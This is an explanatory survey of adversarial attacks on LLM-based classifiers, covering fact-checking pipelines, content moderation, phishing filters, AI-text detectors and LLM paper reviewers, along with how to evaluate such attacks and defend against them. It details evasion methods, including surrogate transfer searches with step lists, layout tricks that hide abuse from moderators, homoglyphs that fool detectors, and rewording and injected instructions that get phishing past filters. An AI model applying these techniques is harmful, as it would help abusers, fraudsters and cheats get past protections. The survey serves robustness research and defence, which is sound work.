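Fact-checking requires a much stricter test of meaning. Changing a date or quantity, or replacing "caused" with "contributed to", can make a false claim true, and then a verdict of "true" is correct. Much of the remaining wording can change freely as long as the new version sounds credible, because people who see the claim have no original to compare it with.

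Essay grading is the awkward case because the correct grade depends partly on the writing. An edit that keeps every argument can still make the essay clearer, so that a higher mark may be right, or clumsier, so that an unchanged mark may be wrong. Evaluators must therefore have people grade the altered essay afresh. The attacker also has to avoid notice if a teacher may read the essay. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tested attacks on LLMs that review academic papers, found that people with experience of academic writing had difficulty locating synonym substitutions even after learning of the attack. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants who knew how many words had changed identified about half of them, but they were reading short reviews, which have fewer words to check.

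### What a sound evaluation reports

Human raters should relabel the texts that the attack counts as successes, or a random sample of them, without seeing the original label. The evaluator should mix in unaltered texts to measure how often the raters are wrong. If the study also requires the same meaning, the evaluator should ask raters whether the changes preserve the meaning rather than whether the texts are "similar". Morris and colleagues observed that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

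Raters often disagree, and a study should say how much. A common measure is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Raters are less consistent about meaning than about language: in *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), kappa was 1.0 for whether rewritten claims were coherent and 0.61 for whether they meant the same as the originals.

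Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters each find the meaning preserved in 83% of texts and agree on 80% of them. Chance agreement is $0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$, so kappa is only 0.29. An alternative measure, AC1, estimates chance agreement as $2 \times 0.83 \times 0.17 \approx 0.28$, so AC1 is 0.72 for the same answers. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* reports both measures for this reason. It also found that individual annotators saw a change of meaning in 4.7% to 32.7% of the claims they judged, so the result of a study with one or two raters could depend heavily on who they are.

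The evaluator also needs a rule for doubtful cases. For *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), a study of rewritten computing problems, three annotators independently scored each of 480 rewrites and were told to reject any they were unsure about. Their kappa was 0.79, and the study dropped the 20 rewrites that a majority rejected. Pfründer and colleagues used a looser filter on their rewritten personal stories. They removed 70 of 293 human rewrites, starting with the least realistic, until there was no longer strong evidence that the remaining rewrites as a group were less realistic than the originals. This makes the groups easier to compare but does not show that each remaining rewrite is valid.

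Finally, the study should give the success rate before and after removing invalid examples. If an attack appears to succeed on 45 of 90 texts and raters reject 15 of the successes, the rate falls from 50% to 33%. As with the softened rewrites, the attack might have found valid examples for some of those 15 texts if the search had used a stricter check, so the rate for valid examples probably lies between 33% and 50%. Applying the raters' standard during the search, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their stricter limits, would narrow that range.

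## What changes when the classifier is a hosted service or one stage of a pipeline

The film festival can't inspect the internals of the hosted LLM that sorts its reviews. It can't zero an attention head, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga did, and it can train the model on adversarial examples only if the provider offers fine-tuning. It can still change the prompt, how the text is cleaned and the rule that turns a label into an action. The attacker is also more limited, seeing only labels and getting few attempts.

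### Limits, fees and rehearsal

A visitor who submits a review to a site can learn its label only by checking whether the review has reached the front page. A commercial fact-checker returns its verdict at once, but it charges for each call and limits how often a customer can call it. Bethany and colleagues estimate that attacking one claim costs $0.30 to $0.50, based on the price of GPT-4o, which they used to write the rewrites. At their success rates against modern pipelines, each successful attack costs $0.75 to $2.50.

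The visitor can avoid most of these limits by rehearsing in a private account, where the service may return probabilities as well as labels and the attempts leave no trace in the festival's records. Rehearsal can also be cheap. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked the hosted decision model Jev, and a search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about $0.10.

The visitor's copy will differ from the original, because the festival's prompt and cleaning rules are private and the festival may have fine-tuned its model. These differences give less protection if the same words cause errors under different prompts. Liu, Wang and Xiao searched for short additions that changed Jev's answer to one question, such as whether a text is about computer science. They then added the same words to other texts and asked Jev a different question. Without any further search, the additions changed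 an average of 18% of the correct answers across 72 pairs of tasks. The share was below 20% in 51 pairs and at least 50% in 11. The additions never mentioned the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same, but a reader would probably find them odd.

An operator whose service returns a confidence score can act on confident answers and send the rest to a person. Hu and colleagues simulated this for Jev with a threshold of 0.8. Under attack, 41.3% of the decisions that the application would normally have carried out went to a person instead, and 23.5% of those it still carried out were wrong. These figures cover all twelve of their attack methods, including injected commands and misleading arguments, so they don't measure how well a threshold works against rewording alone. An attacker can also do harm just by lowering the model's confidence, because that creates more work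 for the festival's few editors.

### Shared models, shared errors

If the festival and a bookshop send reviews to the same LLM service, a wording that misleads the festival's classifier may also mislead the bookshop's. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses this as the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that when many organisations adopt one model, or models trained on the same data, the errors harm the same people at all of them.

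Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a check. Suppose an attack fools each of two models on 20% of texts. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of texts, but if their errors coincide, both fail on 20% and the second model adds no protection.

Choosing a different provider probably leaves an operator somewhere between these extremes. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Forecasting exaggerates the similarity, though, because some of the error comes from outcomes that no model could know. Three forecasters who gave every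 event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors. Both results also concern ordinary mistakes, so they don't establish whether an attack that works on one model would transfer to another.

### Attacking through a surrogate

Let $f$ be the target, $g$ a surrogate, and $A_g(x)$ the altered text that a search against $g$ produces from $x$. The attack's success rate on the target is

$$P\big(f(A_g(x)) \neq y \mid f(x) = y\big).$$

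The transfer rate is high when $f$ and $g$ misclassify the same wordings. An attacker can raise this rate by training the surrogate on the target's answers, or by searching against several surrogates at once so that the altered text doesn't depend on errors specific to one.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) extended the first approach in *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries*. Their method, CEMA, attacks services that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling a text and translating it.

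1. Submit 100 texts to the target and record everything it returns.
2. Turn each text and its outputs into one vector, and sort the vectors into two groups by similarity.
3. Train small surrogates to predict a text's group. Each takes about four minutes on one graphics card.
4. Run three existing attacks against a surrogate and discard any result that is too unlike the original.
5. Submit the version that fools the most surrogates.

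The two groups don't have to match the target's labels. Wang and colleagues expect them to capture some basic property of the texts that all the outputs depend on. For film reviews, that might be whether the writer sounds pleased.

They prompted ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to label each text and translate it into French and Chinese. For comparison, they deleted the last letter from a random 40% of the words in each text. The table gives the share of labels that changed.

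| Texts | ChatGPT-4o, CEMA | ChatGPT-4o, random deletions | Claude 3.5, CEMA | Claude 3.5, random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six emotions | 32.1% | 14.2% | 36.8% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews, five levels | 38.6% | 15.3% | 37.1% | 16.3% |

Random damage changed only 40–48% as many labels as CEMA, which used just 100 queries for the whole collection and one submission per altered text. But these labels are easy to change, because moving a review from "very positive" to "positive" on a five-level scale counts as a success. Wang and colleagues also treat the target's first answer as the true label, so some of the successes may be texts that the model had already labelled wrongly.

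They also attacked Baidu's English–French and Alibaba's English–Chinese translation services. They measured the damage with BLEU, which compares the wording of a translation with a reference and gives 1 for a perfect match. On the film reviews, CEMA lowered BLEU to 0.29 and 0.15, while two attacks designed for translation lowered it only to between 0.51 and 0.60, with over 50,000 queries each. But a low BLEU score doesn't prove that a translation is bad, because if an attack replaces a word in the English, even a faithful translation will differ from the reference.

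The number of queries mattered less than one might expect. Against a small sentiment classifier, CEMA succeeded on 38% of film reviews after 10 queries, 74% after 100 and 88% after 2,000. With one attack to choose from instead of three, the success rate after 100 queries fell from 74% to 50%. In these tests the 100 training texts came from the texts under attack. When Wang and colleagues took them from the other collection, the success rate fell from 74% to 64% on this classifier and from 65% to 36% on another. The festival's visitor could probably do better than these lower rates, because film reviews are easy to find.

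### Several surrogates and ten attempts

The method in *SEP-Attack* doesn't query the target until the altered texts are ready. It uses four small classifiers, already trained for the same task, and measures their combined confidence in the correct label $y$ as

$$\delta(x) = \sum_{n} w_n \Big( P_n(y \mid x) - \max_{y' \neq y} P_n(y' \mid x) \Big),$$

where $P_n$ is the probability from surrogate $n$ and $w_n$ its weight. When $\delta$ falls below zero, the surrogates together prefer a wrong label. The search replaces words with synonyms to push $\delta$ down and deliberately overshoots the limit on changes. It then restores the original words that matter least until the text is back within the limit. Repeating this with four different sets of weights yields a varied pool of altered texts.

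The attacker next chooses the ten texts most likely to transfer. The method swaps a few words in each candidate text and checks whether the surrogates still get the variants wrong. An error that persists after these swaps is less likely to be a quirk of the surrogates. The attacker then submits the ten texts, and the attack counts as a success if any of them changes the target's label.

The table shows results on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. The attacks in the third column searched against the target directly, with 100 queries per review.

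| Target | SEP-Attack | Best direct attack | Best earlier transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | 64.1% | 59.8% | 18.6% |
| Google Cloud | 75.3% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 65.0% | – | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.9% | – | 22.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | – | 16.3% |

The three language models did better on news topics, where SEP-Attack succeeded on 32–42% of texts.

Ten attempts make a large difference. If each altered text had only a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one of ten would succeed with probability

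$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65.$$

The real attempts resemble one another, so each one must usually have had a better chance than that. Still, someone who can post only one review should not expect a 65% success rate. The earlier transfer attacks also had ten attempts, so SEP-Attack's lead most likely comes from its search. The weights and the final selection contributed little. Against BERT on news topics, using random weights lowered the success rate from 58.8% to 57.3%, and skipping the selection lowered it to 58.4%.

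Some of the altered texts no longer mean the same thing as the originals. In one film review, "good performances" became "adequate performances" and an "engaging story" became an "implicate story". The weaker praise and the nonsensical phrase could make a human reader hesitate too, and *SEP-Attack* reports no human check of the altered texts.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *DecisionRobust* how much such a check matters. They attacked Jev with character, word and sentence edits and changes to sensor readings, then sent the resulting 10,093 altered texts unchanged to five other models of the same type. Two LLMs, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered each altered question without seeing the reference answer, and an edit passed the check only if both gave that answer. The attack on a question counts as successful if any edit to that question worked.

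| Model | Success before the check | Success after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (searched directly) | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

Bosun looks like the most robust of the five models before the check but is the least robust after it. The corrected figures may be too low for every model, because the edits most likely to transfer may also be the most likely to mislead the two LLMs that do the checking, in which case the check discards them. Even so, transfer is clearly weaker than direct attack, succeeding at about a third to three-fifths of the rate on Jev.

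### How a fact-checking pipeline fails

Rewriting a claim can cause errors in at least two stages of a fact-checking pipeline, the retrieval stage, which searches for evidence, and the inference stage, which compares the claim with that evidence. Suppose somebody claims that a city halved its bus fares in 2019, when it cut them by a tenth. A rewrite could say that passengers on the municipal road network paid fifty per cent less from that year. A keyword search would miss an article about "bus fares", and the pipeline would reach a verdict without it. Another rewrite could keep "bus fares" but put the amount in the middle of a long sentence about a reduction in prices. The search would find the article, but the inference stage might accept the claim because fares did fall.

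Let $r$ be the probability that the search finds the right evidence, $c$ the probability of a correct verdict with that evidence, and $g$ the probability of a correct verdict without it. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) = rc + (1 - r)g.$$

With $r = c = 0.9$ and $g = 0.5$, the pipeline is right 86% of the time. A rewrite that lowers $r$ to 0.3 reduces this to 62%, and one that lowers $c$ to 0.6 reduces it to 59%. The final verdicts look much the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, since a better inference model helps little when retrieval misses the evidence. An operator who keeps the retrieved documents can find the cause by running the inference stage on the rewritten claim with the evidence for the original, because a correct verdict then means the error came from retrieval.

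Bethany and colleagues attacked four such pipelines from outside, using 500 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. One, Perplexity, is a commercial service with live web search. Verifact and ICL both use Google Search, but Verifact's language model is GPT-4o-mini and ICL's is Qwen2-VL-72B. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that matches keywords. One copy of GPT-4o rewrote each claim, and another revised the first copy's instructions after every failure. The pair could query the pipeline ten times.

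For comparison, Bethany and colleagues ran four word- and character-level attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug. These attacks need probabilities, which the pipelines don't provide, so the team used a RoBERTa classifier as a surrogate to search for adversarial texts.

| Pipeline | Clean accuracy | Best word-level attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
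| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.16% | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.90% | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.18% | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.56% | 95.02% | 97.02% |

Rewriting clearly works better under these conditions, but the comparison is little evidence of how well word-level edits could work. The word-level attacks could query the surrogate only ten times, while TextFooler typically needs more than a hundred queries for a short review. The surrogate also judged each claim without any evidence, so it could not show which edits would disrupt a search. Bethany and colleagues argue that direct access to the pipelines doesn't explain most of the gap, because rewriting with fixed instructions also did far better than the word-level attacks. But the fixed-instruction attack could still try up to ten rewrites on the real pipeline and stop at the first success.

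The result for ClaimBuster needs a different caution, because the system often answered that it had too little information, and Bethany and colleagues counted this as an error. An application could send such claims to a human fact-checker, which would be far less harmful than labeling a false claim "true".

If the success rates are shares of the claims that each pipeline first judged correctly, the three modern pipelines' robust accuracy (the share of claims judged correctly under attack) would be about 69% for Perplexity, 50% for ICL and 49% for Verifact. ICL's lower attack success rate is therefore no advantage, because it makes more mistakes without an attack. About 85% of the statements in the sample are false, so a program that labeled every statement false would be more accurate than ICL or Verifact, and no rewrite could make it label a false statement true.

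### What the successful rewrites had in common

The successful rewrites were 28–54% longer than the originals and harder to read, at roughly college level instead of eighth grade. They rearranged the sentences and used more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues suggest that hedging, extra length and new sentence structure mainly disrupt retrieval, while complexity disrupts inference. They state that this attribution is correlational. They didn't test rewrites with only one of these features or examine what each stage produced.

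They also associate robustness with live search, close links between retrieval and inference, and high accuracy on clean inputs. The four pipelines differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these factors. Verifact was also easier to fool than ICL despite being more accurate, which is evidence against the link between accuracy and robustness.

Hedging can also make a false claim true. If the city cut fares by a tenth, the claim that it halved them is false, but the claim that fares "potentially" fell by half on some routes may be true. Bethany and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims to help set the thresholds for their similarity checks. The raters agreed perfectly on coherence (kappa 1.0) but less well on meaning (kappa 0.61). They did not judge the rewrites that later succeeded, so it is unknown what share of those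 successes were valid.

The rewrites' complexity suggested a defence. Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o restate each claim in simple, direct language before the pipeline saw it.

| Pipeline | Attack success | Attack success with simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% |
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% |

Simplification cut the attack success rate by 40–65%, a good result for a step that requires no access to the pipeline's models. It may work less well against an attacker who prepares for it by looking for rewrites that survive simplification. Simplification could also reduce accuracy on unaltered claims, which Bethany and colleagues do not report. They told the simplifier to remove ambiguous qualifiers, and removing a qualifier from a sincere claim may change whether the claim is true.

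### When the provider changes the model

A provider can also change the classifier when the operator has changed nothing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update parameters, safety policies and serving systems while keeping the same network address. An operator might hope that each new version will be harder to attack.

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found no such trend across successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen on five language tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Some tests altered the texts and others altered the instructions, which the festival's visitor could not change.

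The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed most clearly, scoring 0.189 on unaltered film reviews, while the versions before and after it scored 0.874 and 0.742. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 0.5, so confusing good reviews with bad ones is unlikely to explain the result. Liu and colleagues inspected the output and found that the model often ignored the required answer format. At the festival, a reply such as "The reviewer seems disappointed" would match neither label, and the application's code would decide what happened to the review. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using output modes that allow only the permitted answers, where the service offers them. The model can still choose the wrong label in such a mode.

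The same version resisted jailbreaks better than the other two. Liu and colleagues suspected that safety measures had harmed its classification. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became better at refusing jailbreaks but worse on three classification tasks, including film reviews. A test on one small model can't establish what happened inside GPT-3.5, but it shows that an improvement in one kind of robustness can come with a loss in another.

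Later models also did worse than their predecessors in some tests, but by less. With three worked examples in the prompt, four successive versions of GPT-4 scored 0.871, 0.837, 0.859 and 0.685 on unaltered MNLI sentence pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, the newer version lost a larger share of its accuracy under attack in 11 of 15 comparisons. Like attack success rates, the share lost can make a model look more or less robust than it is. For example, the newest 72-billion-parameter Qwen model lost a smaller share on some tasks without being any more accurate under attack.

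The altered texts came from an existing collection built by attacking older, smaller models. The scores therefore measure how well old examples transfer to each version, and a new search against a given version would probably find more errors. The newest models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so its results are less useful for identifying the most robust current model than for showing that updates can make a classifier worse.

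### Pinning a version and testing the next one

Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 every week from January 2024 under its general name, which points to the version OpenAI currently recommends. In mid-February, OpenAI switched the name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 version. Accuracy dropped noticeably on three of the five tasks, both with and without an attack, and rose on a fourth. An operator could have avoided the switch by pinning the June version, which means requesting it by its full name.

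Pinning a version preserves its errors as well as its strengths, so an attacker who finds a wording that fools it can reuse that wording for months. Pinning is also temporary, because providers usually retire a version after 12 to 18 months, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). Until then, pinning lets the operator choose when to change versions and test the new one first.

A simple first test is to run both versions on the same texts and count how often they disagree. *RADE* (2026) defines this drift as

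$$D = P\big(f_{\text{old}}(x) \neq f_{\text{new}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose the festival tries both versions on 1,000 past reviews and 40 labels change, so $D$ is 4%. If the new version corrects 25 labels and mislabels 15 reviews that the old version got right, accuracy rises by one percentage point. The 15 new errors would not be visible in the overall score, and they might all come from the same kind of review.

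Adversarial examples saved from earlier tests are useful for checking known weaknesses, but they exaggerate the new version's robustness relative to the old one. The old version scores 0% on them because every one of them fooled it. If 40% also fool the new version, it scores 60%, even if a new attack would succeed equally often against both. A fair comparison requires a new search against each version, with the same method and query budget, while the old version is still available.

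In a pipeline, one model update can affect several stages. A fact-checking application might use the same LLM service to simplify claims, write search queries and compare claims with evidence. *AI Assurance* advises retesting each stage when the model changes. Otherwise an operator might see better verdicts on ordinary claims and miss that the new model's search queries fail on reworded ones.

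## Which applications are most exposed

Two applications can use the same language model and face very different risks, because thousands of people may want to deceive only one of them. An operator's exposure depends on who writes the text, what the writer gains from a wrong label, and what happens before anyone notices the error.

### Five questions

An operator can judge exposure by answering five questions, here with the film festival's answers.

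1. Does an interested party write the text? Some reviews may come from people who worked on the films or on rival films.
2. Does one label bring that party a gain? "Favourable" puts a review on the front page.
3. Can the party see the outcome? Anyone can look at the front page.
4. Can the party retry cheaply? Another review costs nothing, unless the website limits each visitor to one.
5. Does a person check the decision before it does harm? The festival's editor reads only the reviews labelled "unfavourable".

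A yes to any of the first four questions raises exposure, and a yes to the fifth lowers it. The answer to the fifth often depends on the kind of error. If the classifier labels praise as a complaint, the editor will see the review and can correct the label. If it labels a disguised complaint as praise, the review goes to the front page without being checked, which is the kind of error people who attack filters usually want.

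Repeated attempts can make an attack likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely does. If each version of a message has a 4% chance of getting past a filter, at least one of 20 versions would get past about 56% of the time, or somewhat less often if the versions resemble one another. A fraudster can send all 20 to different people without seeing how the filter classified them. A job applicant, by contrast, usually sends an employer one résumé and may never learn how the software rated it.

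How easily an attacker can fool a system is a separate matter from how much an error costs. A rough estimate of the loss is

$$\text{loss} = N \times s \times (1 - h) \times c,$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $s$ the share that produce a wrong label, $h$ the share of those errors that a person catches in time, and $c$ the average cost of the rest. Suppose 100 people disguise film reviews, half of them succeed, nobody checks, and each misplaced review costs the festival $2. The loss is $100. If 100 disguised phishing emails reach a company, 4% get past its filter and each of those costs $5,000, the loss is $20,000. The festival's classifier is about twelve times easier to fool, but the company loses 200 times as much.

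### Content moderation

People who post abuse want others to read it. They can see at once whether a post has appeared, and they can usually edit it and try again. Human moderators mostly review posts that the software has flagged or classified with low confidence, so they rarely see abuse that was classified as acceptable with high confidence.

An early demonstration came in February 2017, just after Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. The New York Times planned to use it to flag comments for its moderators. Perspective's website let anyone type in a phrase and see its score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine toxic sample phrases from that website and misspelled the offensive words or put punctuation inside them. The scores fell from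 79–91% to 2–20%, though a reader could still understand every insult. An alteration that worked on a word in one phrase was likely to work on the same word elsewhere, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of alterations instead of searching for new ones each time.

Hosseini and colleagues also produced the opposite error by adding "not" to the phrases. The scores stayed at 65–84% even though the phrases now denied the insults. Both errors suggest that Perspective relied heavily on individual words, because a misspelling disguised the insulting word and a negation left it intact. Nine phrases are too few to estimate a success rate. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on negation, reports that Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 experiment.

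Newer evidence suggests that layout now does more damage than misspellings. In June 2026, *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* reported tests on thirteen moderation systems. The researchers spread the words of a short harmful phrase through an enthusiastic review of a hotel, film or product, and made them stand out with ordinary formatting. A harmless equivalent would be a glowing film review in which the highlighted words form the phrase "dull and far too long".

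Readers notice the highlighted words and join them into the complaint. The classifier receives the whole review as one sequence of tokens, in which praise surrounds and separates those words. The attack adds so much text that it isn't a meaning-preserving edit of the original complaint, but the correct label is still "harmful" as long as readers recognise the complaint.

The table shows the share of harmful texts that five of the systems detected. The ranges cover five categories, such as threats and insults. The misspelling column gives one overall figure for DeepWordBug, the 2018 attack that misspells important words.

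| System | Unaltered | After misspelling | After one layout attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 62–94% | 68% | 1–6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 67% | 12–17% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 91% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 95% | 7–12% |

With three attempts per text, detection fell below 1% across the systems. The figures for misspelled texts all fall within the range for unaltered texts, so many of the misspelled texts that evaded detection would probably have done so without the misspellings. A search tuned to each system might do better. All five systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle layout differently.

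The layout attack works only if people can still read the phrase, so the researchers chose their layouts by experiment. They asked 120 people to compare pairs of texts and pick the one whose harmful phrase was easier to recognise, and used the answers to narrow 108 combinations of arrangement and formatting to 21. Then 250 people read texts on their phones, reported whether they saw anything harmful and typed out what they saw. After the researchers checked the typed answers by hand, the recognition rate averaged 80% across the 21 layouts and reached 92% for the best. The attack with three attempts used layouts in which at least 86% of readers had recognised the phrase.

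The participants knew they were looking for harmful content, so casual readers would probably miss more of it. Guessing explains little of the result, since people shown only harmless texts in a separate test reported harmful content in about 3% of their judgements.

Formatting explains only some of the missed detections. Mixing the harmful words into a review without any visual cue got about 70% of texts past Perspective, and the best layout raised this to 99%. A classifier that receives plain text can't see highlighting, so the increase probably came from the arrangement of the words or from formatting codes left in the text.

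The proposed defences have clear limits. A platform could strip out formatting, but attackers could still mark phrases with capital letters, and about 80% of readers recognised phrases marked this way. Changing the score at which Azure or Perspective blocks a post helped little and lowered accuracy on a balanced set of texts. The effectiveness of warnings in an LLM's prompt depended heavily on their wording and did not generalise well. The researchers recommend building knowledge of these transformations into the model itself, which customers of a hosted moderation service normally cannot do. Operators of small classifiers can retrain them, and even without retraining, four classifiers built on BERT and related models caught 15–20% of the texts after one attempt, more than most of the larger systems.

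The researchers queried the commercial systems through their ordinary customer interfaces and posted nothing on live platforms. A real platform may also suspend accounts and respond to user complaints, but these arrive only after people have read the post.

### Spam and phishing

Phishing filters are exposed because attackers gain when a filter labels their email "safe", and they can send many versions at almost no cost. Phishing emails try to trick recipients into handing over a password or money, so attackers learn that a version worked when they receive a reply or a stolen password. Usually nobody checks the email between the filter and the recipient, and a single error can be expensive.

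Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. They selected 200 phishing emails that all three models had labelled correctly, then had GPT-4o rewrite each one in professional business language while keeping its meaning and every request. They removed refusals and garbled results, which left 189 emails, but this is a weaker check than asking readers whether the meaning had changed.

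GPT-4o missed 4.2% of the reworded emails, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none. The rewording did not use the models' answers. Sultana and colleagues tested a rewriting loop that got about half of spam messages past GPT-4o after eight rounds of feedback, though many of those rewrites had lost the link or phone number that a spammer needs.

Grok-3's perfect result is weak evidence of robustness, because the model also flagged many legitimate emails. The table shows each model's results on reworded phishing alongside its false alarms on 170 legitimate English emails.

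| Model | Legitimate emails flagged | Reworded phishing missed | Reworded phishing with injection missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 12.7% | 2.9% |

Among the three models, those with more false alarms missed fewer reworded emails. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but one would expect this order if they differed mainly in how readily they label an email as phishing. At these rates, if a company received 900 legitimate emails a day, Grok-3 would quarantine about 217 of them and Claude Sonnet 4 about 22. An operator who tested the models only on reworded emails would choose the one that quarantines the most legitimate mail.

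The false alarm rate also depends on the email's language. When Hasan and colleagues translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude Sonnet 4's false alarm rate rose from 2.4% to an average of 24.1%.

The last column of the table concerns prompt injection. Hasan and colleagues tested six instructions for the model, adding each one separately to all 189 reworded emails. Adding an instruction made the attack much less successful against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. It probably made the email more suspicious, since an honest sender has no reason to discuss how software should classify the message.

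In another test, 1,000 phishing emails kept their original wording except for one added instruction. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 1.3% and Grok-3 missed 12.3%. These figures appear to include emails the models would have missed anyway, so they probably overstate the effect of the injection. All the instructions were fixed and rather blunt, and a more carefully written one could be more effective.

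### Detectors of AI-written text

A detector of AI-written text labels a document "human" or "machine". A student who submits a chatbot's essay wants it labeled "human", and if the school uses a publicly available detector, the student can test the essay on it before submitting. Labeling human writing "machine" can also be harmful, because it may lead to an accusation against someone who wrote every word.

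In the clearest recent test, which Creanga and Dinu published in October 2026, 41% of machine-written texts evaded a RoBERTa detector after homoglyphs replaced 20% of the characters. A teacher reading such an essay sees nothing unusual, so human review offers little protection, but a simple program can find the substituted characters and change them back.

Rewording was much less effective. Creanga and Dinu had Mistral-7B, a small open model, rewrite machine-written texts three times to make them sound more human, and the detector still caught 95% of them. Translating texts into French, then German, then back into English let only 2% evade detection. The correct label was still "machine" in every case, because a machine did the rewriting. Mistral's rewriting also made the vocabulary more varied, which raises this detector's scores. The share of distinct verbs rose from 77% to 92%. Attackers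 who follow the common advice to paraphrase could therefore make this detector more confident.

The operator can't solve the problem by acting only on very confident scores. At a threshold high enough to clear all the human-written academic abstracts it had wrongly flagged, the detector caught just 1.2% of machine-written texts. These results come from one English-language detector, tested mainly on text from Bloomz, an older open model. Commercial detectors may have different weaknesses.

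### Grading and peer review

Students and authors want high scores, but they usually submit only once, and the first score they see is the one that counts. Because an LLM grader gives a score instead of choosing between two labels, even a small increase can help them. The best recent test of rewording in this kind of task used LLMs that review scientific papers. School essays are shorter, but grading them is similar because the model must also judge the quality of an argument separately from its style.

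In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident version and a hedged version, with instructions to leave the scope and evidence of every claim unchanged. Six LLMs then reviewed one version at a time and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of papers for which each version received the higher rating, and the share that would have been accepted in only one version.

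| Reviewer | Confident rated higher | Hedged rated higher | Only confident accepted | Only hedged accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold, so the higher scores they gave to confident wording rarely changed a decision.

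This bias harms unusually cautious authors more than it helps manipulative ones. An author who wanted to exploit it would start from the original paper, where the gains were smaller. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, while the hedged versions scored significantly lower with all six models. The originals contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the hedged versions, so the rewriting model had few hedges to remove.

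Some of the lower ratings may also have been fair, because "the method may reduce errors" claims less than "the method reduces errors", whatever instructions the rewriting model received. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked the content with automatic measures. On one of these, factual consistency with the original, hedged papers scored 0.895 and confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedging and emphasising expressions raised the hedged papers' score to 0.935, so the hedges account for part of the difference.

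Ratings also vary arbitrarily. Macharla Vasu and colleagues made another pair of versions, one with features of native English writing and one with features of non-native writing. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the native version higher for 33% of papers and lower for 32%. Counting every higher rating as a successful attack would give a success rate of about a third for a change that made no difference on average. *Breaking the Reviewer* reported success rates of 71–92% for textual attacks on LLM reviewers. Its statistical test showed that chance could not explain the overall rise in scores, but chance may explain some individual successes.

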